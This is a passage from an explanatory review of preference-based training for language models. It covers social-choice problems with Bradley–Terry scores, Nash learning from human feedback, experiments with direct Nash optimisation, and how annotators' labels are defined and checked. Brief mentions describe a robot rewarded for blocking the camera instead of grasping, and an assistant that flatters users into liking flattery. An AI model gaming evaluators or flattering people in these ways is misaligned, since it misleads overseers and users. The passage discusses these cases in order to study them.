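When training minimises a weighted sum of losses, a step that reduces the sum may still make one criterion worse. The new algorithm adjusts the direction of each step to help the criterion that would otherwise do worst. This correction can go too far and favour the criterion that the developer cares about less, so the algorithm caps each criterion's share of the correction at that criterion's weight. In tests on summarisation and safety with the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, the algorithm gave better trade-offs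 than existing methods.

The proof shows that training approaches a point where no small change improves every criterion at once. Ordinary training on the weighted sum also settles at such points, so the evidence for preferring the new method comes from its experiments. The method keeps one implicit score per criterion, and the developer still has to decide how much weight to give harmlessness.

### When no single score fits

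Weights can settle a conflict between criteria, but when people disagree, their combined preferences may not form a consistent ranking. In the earlier example, three equally large groups rank the answers a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, so each answer loses to another by two to one.

A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to these labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem that, with unlimited labels and no restriction on the scores, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda score, the share of comparisons an answer wins against a randomly drawn alternative. If all three answers are equally common in the data, they tie. But suppose half of the sampled answers are b and a quarter each are a and c. Counting an answer's comparison with itself as a tie, answer a wins 54 percent of the time, b 50 percent and c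 46 percent. Answer a ranks first only because the model that generated the data wrote many copies of b.

The number of labels from each group also matters. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* gives a threshold above which one group always determines the whole learned ranking. With ten possible behaviours, the threshold is 90 percent of the labels. In an experiment with simulated robots, one group contributed ten times as much data as the others. The reward model still ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, because everyone agreed on that, but it gave too much reward to what the large group wanted.

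### The Nash winner

Another goal, from game theory, is to find a policy that no other policy beats, rather than the answer with the highest score. People prefer such a policy's answers at least half the time when they compare them with any other policy's. Rafailov and colleagues mention it under the name "von Neumann winner". It is also a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the player whose answer people prefer wins.

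In the example, a policy that always answers a is not a Nash winner, because people prefer c to a two thirds of the time. The same is true of always answering b or c. Against a policy that gives each answer a third of the time, a rival that always answers a ties when the policy answers a, wins two thirds of the time when it answers b, and wins one third of the time when it answers c, which averages to one half. By symmetry, a rival that always answers b or c also wins half the time, and so does any mixture of the three. The equal mix is therefore the Nash winner, and any other mix loses to some rival. For example, if the policy answered a half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each, a rival that always answered c would win 54 percent of the time.

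This mix fairly represents a population that disagrees, but each user sees one answer at a time. Someone who asks the same question three times may get three incompatible answers, which is a problem for advice about a contract, though not for the opening line of a poem.

If one answer wins a majority against each of the others, the Nash winner always gives that answer, which can also be controversial. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers a > b > c and 40 percent rank them b > c > a. Answer a beats both b and c by 60 to 40, so the Nash winner always gives a. But b wins an average of 70 percent of its comparisons and a wins 60 percent, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair puts b first. Nobody ranks b last, while 40 percent of people rank a last. A developer who wants to avoid answers that a large minority dislikes therefore has a reason to keep the single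 score, even though it overrules the majority. Halpern and colleagues note the usual complaint that this choice favours bland answers.

### Learning by self-play

Nash learning from human feedback, proposed in 2023, trains a language model towards this goal. The developer first fits a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two answers together and estimates the chance that people prefer the first answer. Because the network does not score each answer separately, it can represent cyclic preferences. The developer then trains the policy against versions of itself.

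Suppose the policy currently answers a half the time and b and c a quarter each. Against that policy, c wins 54 percent of the time, a 50 percent and b 46 percent, so training makes c more common and b rarer. Once c is common, b starts to win more often, and training shifts back towards b. The policy can keep circling the equal mix without settling on it. The basic guarantee therefore applies to the average of all versions of the policy, not to the last one. Adding a KL penalty for both players gives the game exactly one equilibrium, and Tsai and colleagues report that the last policy has also been proven to converge in this version.

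A pairwise preference model needs 45 comparisons to rank ten answers, while a reward model needs only ten scores. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, reduce this computation by giving each answer an ordinary score and a short list of numbers that represents its place in possible cycles. They show that an earlier model with only the list could not always represent the simple case where one answer beats every member of a cycle. Their combined model improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23 percent with one small language model. A gain of that size does not show that cycles are a large part of the problem in ordinary data.

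How close training can get to the Nash winner depends on the preference model's errors and the data's coverage. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) study a developer who cannot retrain a model but can draw many answers from it, compare them all with a preference model, and choose the mix that no other mix beats. Let ε be the typical error in the preference model's probabilities, and let C be a measure of coverage equal to one divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer. With enough samples, the best rival's win rate against the chosen mix exceeds one half by at most 1.5 × ε × C.

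If the typical error is one percentage point and the rarest answer has a probability of 10 percent, no rival wins more than 65 percent of the time. If the rarest answer has a probability of 1 percent, the limit is above 100 percent and guarantees nothing. Real language models have countless rare answers, so the formula can't provide a useful guarantee for them. But Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. An error that is harmless for common answers can therefore do a lot of damage when the best answer is one the model almost never gives. In their experiments on three preference datasets, the method improved substantially on the untrained model, and on a summarisation task it matched a preference-trained model.

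### Direct Nash optimisation in practice

Direct Nash optimisation has had the most detailed recent test of any Nash method on language models. In theory, each round of the method scores an answer by how often people would prefer it to the current policy's own answers, then moves the policy towards high-scoring answers. Tsai and colleagues rebuilt the practical version from its published description and ran it on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

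Training ran in three rounds, each with a third of the 63,967 prompts in a public dataset. In each round, the current model wrote five answers to every prompt, and GPT-4o graded these and one answer of its own from 0 to 6. Answers graded at least 5 were paired with answers graded at least two points lower, though a one-point gap was enough when the small model's answer beat GPT-4o's. The model then trained on these pairs, and some from earlier rounds, with the DPO loss.

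Tsai and colleagues measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with its own, and a statistical adjustment corrected for judges' bias toward long answers. For comparison, they also trained both models with ordinary DPO on existing answers from seventeen older models.

| Win rate against GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
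| DPO on ready-made answers | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| Nash optimisation, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| Nash optimisation, round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| Nash optimisation, round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4% | 23.1% |

The gains are large, but the game theory may have contributed little to them. In a separate set of Llama runs, the full method reached 43.9 percent. Without GPT-4o's own answers among the candidates, it reached only 37.0 percent, the same as ordinary DPO. This suggests that much of the benefit came from a stronger model's answers, although the comparison was not controlled, because the two runs used different data and amounts of training. Dropping the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the result by about ten points. Varying the number of answers per prompt from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1 points.

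The practical version also differs from the theory in how it scores answers. In theory, an answer's score is its win rate against the current policy, so the score changes as the policy changes, which lets the method handle cyclic preferences. The practical version uses a grade for relevance and correctness, which has no reason to change with the policy. It gives each answer one number, much as a reward model does. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cyclic preferences, although such preferences are the main reason for using a Nash method.

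GPT-4o was the teacher, the grader, the judge and the opponent, so part of the improvement may only mean that the small models learned to write like GPT-4o. When a larger open model replaced GPT-4o as the grader, Llama kept 62 percent of its gain and Mistral 82 percent, but GPT-4o was still the judge. Mistral's answers also grew from an average of 1,375 characters to 7,506, and nobody has checked that the length adjustment works for answers that long. Each result comes from a single run with models from 2024. The whole procedure needed fairly modest resources, about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four graphics processors.

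### Is a worst-case opponent the right one?

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* objects that Nash learning is too pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for the opponent that would do best against it. Its alternative starts with an answer from the reference policy and repeatedly replaces it with another. An answer is more likely to be chosen as the replacement if more people prefer it to the current one. The frequencies of the answers eventually settle, and they become the new policy. In the three-group example, if the reference policy gives the answers equally often, this also produces the equal mix.

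When the strength of every preference is the difference between two scores, both methods give the same policy as RLHF. When this is nearly true, the first round reproduces RLHF and the second makes most of the correction for cycles. A developer with few cycles in the data could therefore stop after two rounds, although this conclusion rests on mathematics and has not yet been shown in experiments.

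The objection has some force, since users don't choose rival answers to make an assistant lose. But an average-case goal needs a set of rivals to average over, and the Borda example shows that the choice of set can determine the winner. A worst-case goal doesn't depend on that choice, at least until a KL penalty ties the policy to a reference.

Halpern and colleagues also give a formal argument for the Nash winner. Suppose each annotator has a hidden satisfaction between 0 and 1 with each answer, and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in satisfaction multiplied by η. Many patterns of satisfaction produce the same preference percentages, so any method may pick a policy that leaves people less satisfied on average than they could have been. For large η, the best possible average satisfaction is at most about η/2 times the Nash winner's, and no method that uses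 one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller ratio. For the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry score, the worst-case ratio is at least about η, so the guarantee is at best half as good. The result takes average satisfaction as the goal, so someone who cares most about the least satisfied people would need a different result.

### Choosing a method

DPO is a sensible starting point for most language-model projects with a fixed set of comparisons, provided that the responses resemble those the reference policy generates and training does not repeat them too many times. If the developer can pay for judgements of new responses, they should probably do that before changing the loss function. A separate reward model is worth building when the developer needs to score a great many new responses or wants to test the scores before training on them. Contrastive preference learning suits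 robots and other sequential tasks where practice is expensive and recorded behaviour is plentiful.

A Nash method is worth considering when the developer has evidence of cycles. Finding them requires many annotators to judge all three pairs among the same three responses, judgments that ordinary datasets rarely include. Without that evidence, the extra work of comparing answers in pairs is hard to justify.

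All of these methods assume the labels correctly show what people want. In the grasping task, annotators preferred clips in which the robot hand only blocked the camera's view of the object. A reward model trained on such labels gives those clips a high score, and a direct method makes the behaviour more likely. If everyone who watches the clips makes the same mistake, blocking the view is also the Nash winner, because they prefer it to every alternative. Losses that tolerate random errors do not help, because they require correct labels to outnumber wrong ones.

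## Deciding what makes a preference label correct

To call a label mistaken, we have to say what it should have matched. The grasping task had an easy standard, which was whether the robot hand held the object. But if an annotator and a colleague disagree about which of two replies to a grieving user is better, neither can show the other to be wrong until someone decides whether the label should match the company's policy, the taste of most readers, or what actually helps grieving people.

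Researchers seldom say what makes a preference label correct. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They found the papers by following citations from four well-known works, all closely tied to training on human feedback, so the sample leans towards researchers who think in terms of preferences. But they favoured highly cited papers, so using preferences this way is at least common in influential work.

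### Three jobs for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs that annotators can do: extension, evidence and authority. Each job needs different people, questions and checks.

Under **extension**, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every pair themselves. The designers should choose people who are likely to judge as they would, and ask questions such as "Which response best fits company policy?" To check the labels, the designers label some of the pairs themselves and compare. An annotator who disagrees with them is wrong by definition. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

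Preference labels can serve as **evidence** when the annotators know something the designers don't, so the designers have reason to change their minds when the labels surprise them. If the question concerns a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, the annotators should know the subject, and agreement among them is a good sign. If it concerns what a community thinks, such as whether a joke is offensive, the designers need either a representative sample or people who are good at judging what others think. A suitable question is "Would most people find this offensive?" Agreement is a poor test in this case because the aim is to find out how much people differ.

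**Authority.** The annotators decide how the system should behave, much as a legislature would. They answer the question "Should the system be able to produce this?", and their labels count because of who gave them. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator lacks this authority. A group can gain it if it is randomly chosen or representative and the developer agrees to follow its decisions. The developer can't check the group's labels against its own, but an outsider can examine how the developer chose the panel, whether its members understood the question, and whether the developer did what they decided.

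People who work for a developer and answer its questions have authority over it only to the extent that some arrangement binds the developer. Coyne answers doubts about their authority by pointing out that governments create independent agencies that supervise them. But such an agency usually has a law behind it, while a developer can drop an unwelcome panel result without telling anyone.

### One response, three standards

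Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a hit song that contains a slur. One response prints the word and the other masks it with asterisks. An annotator doesn't mind the word herself, thinks most people do, and knows that company policy is to mask it. She also believes that an assistant should give users the lyrics they ask for. Her honest label depends on the question:

| Question | Her label | What would show that it is wrong |
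|---|---|---|
| Which response best fits company policy? | Masked | The designers choose the printed version |
| Which response would most people find less offensive? | Masked | A good survey finds the opposite |
| Which response should the assistant give? | Printed | Nothing about the label itself, only a fault in how the developer chose or instructed the panel |

Suppose that 100 people label this pair and 55 choose the printed version. If their job was to apply the policy, 55 labels are wrong, and the developer should probably rewrite the instructions. If they were a random sample reporting their own reactions, none of the labels is wrong. They give an estimate that 55 percent of the population prefers the printed version, with a margin of error of about ten points, which is too wide to show which version most people prefer. If they were a panel with the authority to decide and had agreed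 to do so by majority, the printed version wins, and the margin of error is irrelevant.

Annotators told to choose the "less harmful" response have to guess which job they have. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that the instruction did not say by whose standard. He suggests that such wording may partly explain why annotators often disagree. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to give three groups the same pairs and word the question differently for each group.

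Coyne would consult community views on the song lyrics, because whether a word is offensive depends on how people take it. He would leave an assistant's tone mostly to its designers, since it is their product and no tone is objectively correct. He favours a representative panel for political controversies, even when the question has a factual answer, because refusing to answer also has political consequences.

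Asking annotators only which response is better can mix all of these questions. Coyne therefore recommends collecting labels separately for each quality, with annotators and checks suited to it. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts. Any method that produces a single score also weights the qualities, usually without anyone noticing.

### When agreement is a warning

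When annotators apply a policy, each question has one right answer, so high agreement suggests that they have understood the policy. But they may all have misread it in the same way, so the designers also need their own labels to compare against.

If a panel represents the public, its expected agreement rate depends on how divided the public is. When 60 percent of the population prefers A to B, two randomly chosen people give the same label 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the developer reports 90 percent agreement on that question, the panel must be split about 95 to 5 rather than 60 to 40. The developer may have recruited people who think alike, or told them what to answer. But 90 percent agreement would be unremarkable on a question that divides nobody, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the public's split.

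Ordinary quality control can produce the same result. Suppose the developer dismisses every annotator who disagrees with the majority on this question. Agreement rises from 52 to 100 percent, but the data no longer includes the views of 40 percent of the population. If the annotators had instead been applying a policy, the same dismissals would have removed the people who misunderstood it.

Coyne calls combining extension and authority inconsistent, because a developer can't select people for agreeing with the company and then claim that the public decided. He warns that such a claim also appears to shift responsibility for harmful outputs to the annotators, although the developer kept control. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the jurors were randomly chosen.

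### Reliable, valid and representative

Agreement measures reliability, which is how consistently repeated or parallel measurements give the same label. Validity is how well the label measures what it should. If every annotator mistakes a hand in front of the camera for a grasp, the labels are perfectly reliable but not valid. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the question of validity has to come before the question of how to combine labels, because combining them is pointless if they don't measure preferences.

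Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can label the same pair the same way month after month, so a consistency test would not reveal that they interpret the word differently. A developer who mistakes their disagreement for a difference in values might give each user a personalised model, when the remedy is a clearer question. To distinguish differences in interpretation from differences in values, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators how they understand the criterion, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

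Representativeness is a property of the group of annotators. A random sample of a thousand adults represents the public well but is a poor source on drug doses, and three pharmacists are a good source without representing anyone. A sample can also match the population in age, sex and income while its members answer carelessly. Careless answers matter less when the developer only needs an average, because random errors partly cancel out. If everyone reads the question in an unintended way, more people won't help. (Evidence on how stable people's answers are comes with the checks on annotators.)

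### What averaging does to people who differ

Even if every label is valid, a developer who wants one score per response has to combine labels from people who want different things. In the earlier population, where 60 percent rank A > B > C and 40 percent rank B > C > A, A wins both of its majority votes but B has the higher average win rate (70 percent against 60). With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit scores B at 0.31, A at 0 and C at −1.24:

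| Pair | Share of labels | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although 60 percent preferred A, and more labels won't correct this. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of why. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rates have the same sum as its observed win rates: 42 + 78 = 60 + 60 for A, and 58 + 82 = 40 + 100 for B. A response's predicted total rises with its score, so the response with the higher observed total must have the higher score. This explains the earlier result about Borda scores, which come from a voting rule called the Borda count.

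Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting scores to these majority labels ranks responses by how many majority votes they win, which puts A first. But each pair needs enough annotators to identify the majority reliably. If three randomly chosen people vote on each pair, A wins the vote against B 65 percent of the time, and B still ranks first. With five people, A wins 68 percent of the time and ranks first. A developer who chooses the number of annotators based on cost could therefore change which response the policy learns to give.

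Whether A or B should come first depends on the annotators' job. If they were applying a policy, the 40 percent are probably mistaken, and a majority vote removes their errors. If the labels are evidence of what a community thinks, a majority vote discards the evidence that the community is divided. If the annotators had the authority to decide which should come first, majority rule is the usual starting point, though somebody would have to justify it to a minority that is always outvoted.

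### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement between people as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, or a passing mood. The paper shows that standard fitting combines labels across these contexts by the Borda count.

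Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20 percent, who are poorer, gain 20 units. The average effect is a gain of 3.2, but 80 percent of the labels favour leaving the grant out, so the chatbot learns to do that. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, the labels would be the same, but the average effect of mentioning the grant would be a loss of 0.4, and leaving it out would be right on that measure.

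Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. But they also prove that the learned ranking does match average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. That condition is plausible for careless clicks, but not for a grant that matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another.

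People can also benefit from misreporting their rankings under the Borda count. Suppose the 60 percent who favour A claim to rank A > C > B. B now beats C in only 40 percent of comparisons, so B's average win rate falls from 70 to 40 percent and A comes first. Annotators who are paid to apply a policy have little reason to do this, but panel members who know that their labels decide the system's behaviour have a clear reason. The panel therefore has the best claim to authority but is also the most exposed to strategic voting.

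### Keeping the disagreement

One reply is to learn a range of scores for each response, which is what distributional preference learning does. In its simplest version, each response has a mean score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A large spread indicates that something the model can't see is affecting the labels.

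Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but they hid which criterion applied. The responses themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone, 77 percent with harmlessness labels alone, and 53 percent with both. A second version of the method gave 63, 53 and 41 percent, so the drop is more informative than any single figure.

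They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher for 25 percent of the prompts. The second version did so for 13 percent when it ranked responses by a pessimistic estimate near the bottom of each range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the standard model. The test used ready-made responses, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on these scores would behave.

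Pessimism suits this case because the disagreement came from a conflict between helpfulness and harm. But it would probably make the admissions chatbot even less likely to mention the Pell Grant, since it lowers the score of answers people disagree about. A developer can use a wide spread to locate disagreement, but a person still has to find out who disagrees and why.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, propose giving the user several responses to choose from. They prove that a suitably trained policy can produce k responses such that the user has at least a k/(k + 1) chance of liking one of them as much as any rival's single response. That is two thirds with two responses and 80 percent with four, and no method can guarantee more in general. In the 60/40 population, showing both A and B gives everyone their favourite, while a Nash winner would only repeat A. Offering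 a choice works well for the tone of a wedding speech, which affects mainly the user, but it can't settle whether an assistant should help someone harass a neighbour.

### Are preferences the right target at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even perfectly measured preferences are the wrong target, because people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a comparison records only the result. If someone prefers a blunt medical answer to a gentle one, the label doesn't show whether they value honesty or were in a hurry, and these reasons lead to different choices in the next conversation. Some options also can't be compared, such as therapies that are better on different criteria, but a forced choice between them still produces an ordinary label.

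Preferences also change, and the system itself can change them. People often adjust to having little by wanting less, and an assistant that flatters its users may teach them to like flattery. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring how well a system satisfies expressed preferences can't show whether it respects people or shapes what they want. Designers could try to fix this by counting only the preferences people would have if they were informed and free of addiction or bias. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that they would first need a standard from outside the preferences to decide which influences to remove.

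Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves give the best answer to this objection. Annotators for language models usually judge which response better follows the instructions or avoids harm, and rarely report what they want in their own lives. Their comparisons can therefore serve as evidence about the standard for a role, such as that of a good assistant, and the system should meet that standard. On this view, a label can be wrong even if it truthfully reports what the annotator likes. For example, an annotator who enjoys flattery should still mark it down if a good assistant wouldn't flatter.

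This answer justifies using comparisons, but within limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single learned score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort. They doubt that scores learned from such judgements can guide an assistant across a person's whole life. The answer also makes preference-based training somewhat less convenient, because someone has to describe the standard well enough for annotators to apply the same one, even though it doesn't have to be a formula.

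Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that if the parties hold harmful values, a fair negotiation may endorse them, and proposes a floor of requirements that no preference can override. A floor would protect a minority from a hostile majority, which neither the Borda count nor a majority vote can guarantee. But people also disagree about what the floor should include, and whoever writes it needs the kind of authority that Coyne finds hard to give to annotators.

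## Checking human annotators

Once a developer has decided what a label should match, it can check whether its annotators' labels do. Most of the usual checks are for inattention, and can detect an annotator who clicks at random. They seldom detect one who reads every response carefully but makes the same mistake each time, which does more damage because the errors don't average out.

### Agreement between annotators

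The simplest check gives the same pairs to two annotators and counts how often they choose the same response. The raw percentage can mislead, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators agree on 73 percent of pairs, and each picks the first response half the time. They would agree on 50 percent of pairs by chance, so kappa is 0.23/0.50, or 0.46, which means their agreement is a little under halfway from chance to perfect. Now suppose two other annotators label single responses as harmful or harmless, and each labels 90 percent of them harmless. Chance agreement is then 82 percent, so if they agree on 90 percent of responses, kappa is only 0.44.

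Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. Two people judged each pair, choosing A, B or neither. They made the same choice 59 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. This version of kappa treats A against B as a worse disagreement than A against neither. At another time, the same people rated each response separately from 1 to 5. Converted into preferences, these ratings had 54 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.38. The study therefore found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, although greater reliability is a common reason for collecting comparisons.

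The researchers also compared each person's choices with the preferences implied by that person's ratings. These matched 60 percent of the time, about as often as two different people's choices did, though the mismatches were milder (kappa 0.50). Pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format rarely did so in the other. Low agreement can therefore result from how the question is asked, and the statistic alone is not enough to decide whether to change the question, the pairs or the people. The researchers had deliberately left "quality" undefined, so clearer instructions might have produced more agreement.

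Dropping the 13 percent of pairs with the largest disagreements raised kappa to 0.64. But removing disagreements always raises agreement, so the higher figure doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. Agreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that all the annotators make, as in the grasping task.

### Questions with known answers

A developer can check annotators by mixing in pairs whose right answer it already knows, often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two conditions for them. The answer must be certain, or careful annotators will fail. The question must also look like all the others, or annotators will concentrate on it and put less effort into the rest.

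To find such pairs with little effort, they run an existing reward model over the data and take the pairs it is most certain about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90 percent of the most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts can then filter these pairs. I think this step should be required, because a reward model that favours long answers could be very certain that a wrong answer is better, and the check would then penalise annotators who resist that bias.

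They tested the idea on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Ninety people each judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were checks. Half the people saw golden questions as checks, and the other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone who got both checks right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

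| Type of check | Accuracy on other pairs, passed | Accuracy on other pairs, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Printed instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap between the two groups was 11 points with the golden questions and 7 with the printed instructions. With 45 people per condition, the four-point difference between these gaps could easily be chance. The result is better evidence for using some kind of check than for choosing golden questions over printed instructions. The people who failed were still right about four times in five, so one failure is weak evidence against an annotator.

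Two questions are also too few to judge an individual, because someone who guesses passes both a quarter of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions. Even then, a pass shows only that the annotator can judge easy pairs when paying attention. It reveals little about how well they judge hard pairs, for which the developer has no certain answers.

### Expert review

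An expert can instead check a sample of an annotator's ordinary work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to work out how large the sample should be. In this model, the annotator attends to each pair with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. An attentive annotator chooses as a random member of the population would. If 70 percent of people prefer A, an attentive annotator picks A 70 percent of the time, so a label for B is not necessarily an error.

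The chance that the annotator and the expert agree is

(1 + cη)/2,

where c measures how clear the pairs are to both of them. For one pair, c is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that an attentive annotator prefers A and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are certain to choose A, c is 1. If each would choose A 72 percent of the time, c is about 0.2.

Suppose one annotator always attends and another attends 80 percent of the time. If c averages 0.2, the first agrees with the expert on 60 percent of pairs and the second on 58 percent. A developer needs about 6,500 expert labels per annotator to tell them apart with a 5 percent chance of mistaking either one for the other.

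Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculate a lower limit for any method, assuming that the reviewer knows exactly what share of people prefers each response. Even with this knowledge, it takes 100 to 500 checks per annotator to bring the errors down to a reasonable level on the PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra datasets. Skywork needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. Real reviewers will need more checks, because they don't know these shares and a simple count of agreements gives close calls as much weight as clear pairs.

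If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, having experts check several hundred of them every week is hardly practical. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the labelling, and would then need a way to check the experts.

Expert review is much better at finding people who have misunderstood a policy. If an annotator who understands the policy matches the designers' own labels 90 percent of the time, about 40 checks are enough to identify one who matches them only 70 percent of the time. The reviewer can also ask annotators for their reasons, which may reveal what they misunderstood.

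### Repeated pairs

Liu, Wang and colleagues' alternative is to show annotators some of the same pairs twice. They assume that an attentive annotator changes their answer with probability δ/2, while an inattentive one changes it half the time. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

With δ = 0.1, an annotator who always attends is consistent on 95 percent of repeats, and one who attends 80 percent of the time is consistent on 86 percent. The developer can distinguish them with about 110 repeats and doesn't need an expert. The table uses the same 5 percent error limits throughout and assumes that attentive annotators never fail a known-answer question.

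| Check | Always attends | Attends 80% of the time | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer questions | 100% | 90% | about 30 |
| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
| Expert review, c = 0.5 | 75% | 70% | about 860 |
| Expert review, c = 0.2 | 60% | 58% | about 6,500 |

A consistently wrong annotator passes a repeat test. Someone who always chooses the longer response will be perfectly consistent without reading either one.

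Annotators can also fail for reasons other than carelessness. The formula depends only on the product η(1 − δ), so an attentive annotator who often wavers, with δ = 0.3, is consistent on 85 percent of repeats, almost the same as the 86 percent of the less attentive annotator above. The Bradley–Terry model uses wavering on close pairs to estimate how close two responses are, so such wavering isn't necessarily a fault. Developers should repeat mostly clear pairs, or give everyone the same repeats, before dismissing anyone for inconsistency.

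Repeats and golden questions don't work when the annotators are ordinary users, because the developer doesn't choose their prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes giving each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model 70 percent of the time, a user who chooses it half the time is probably guessing. The developer must already know the 70 percent figure, because the same choices can come from different levels of attention. A user who chooses the stronger model 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive, if attentive people prefer it 60 percent of the time. If attentive people always prefer it, the same user could be paying attention a fifth of the time and guessing the rest. A user who prefers the weaker model's style would also look inattentive.

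### What repeats found in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses by how much they liked them. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts by how harmful an answer would be. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points, not choices between two responses.

The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36 percent) in PluriHarms. For the typical annotator, the share was 56 percent in PRISM and 37 percent in PluriHarms. But in a robustness check with the same thresholds, apparently drawing on a wider pool, 24,138 of 43,933 PRISM pairs (55 percent) were inconsistent. The PRISM rate therefore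 depends heavily on how the pairs are selected.

Many of these differences may be reasonable, because similar prompts can receive different responses. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 44 had exactly the same prompt, response and model. The scores within these 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average, and the researchers sorted the pairs by probable cause.

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
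|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Misread task or response | 4 | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the question |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections |

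Ghafouri and colleagues took the categories from survey research, which has long found that people answer questions they have no opinion about. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the table can't show how common such differences are. The sorting also relied on judgement. The researchers put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges into "no real opinion", largely because they could think of no preference anyone might have about such a reply.

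Inconsistent scores don't necessarily mean inconsistent choices. An annotator who gives a greeting 10 one day and 100 another may still choose the same greeting from a pair both times. But choices were no more reliable than ratings in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, which is a reason not to rely on this.

### Reworded and reordered questions

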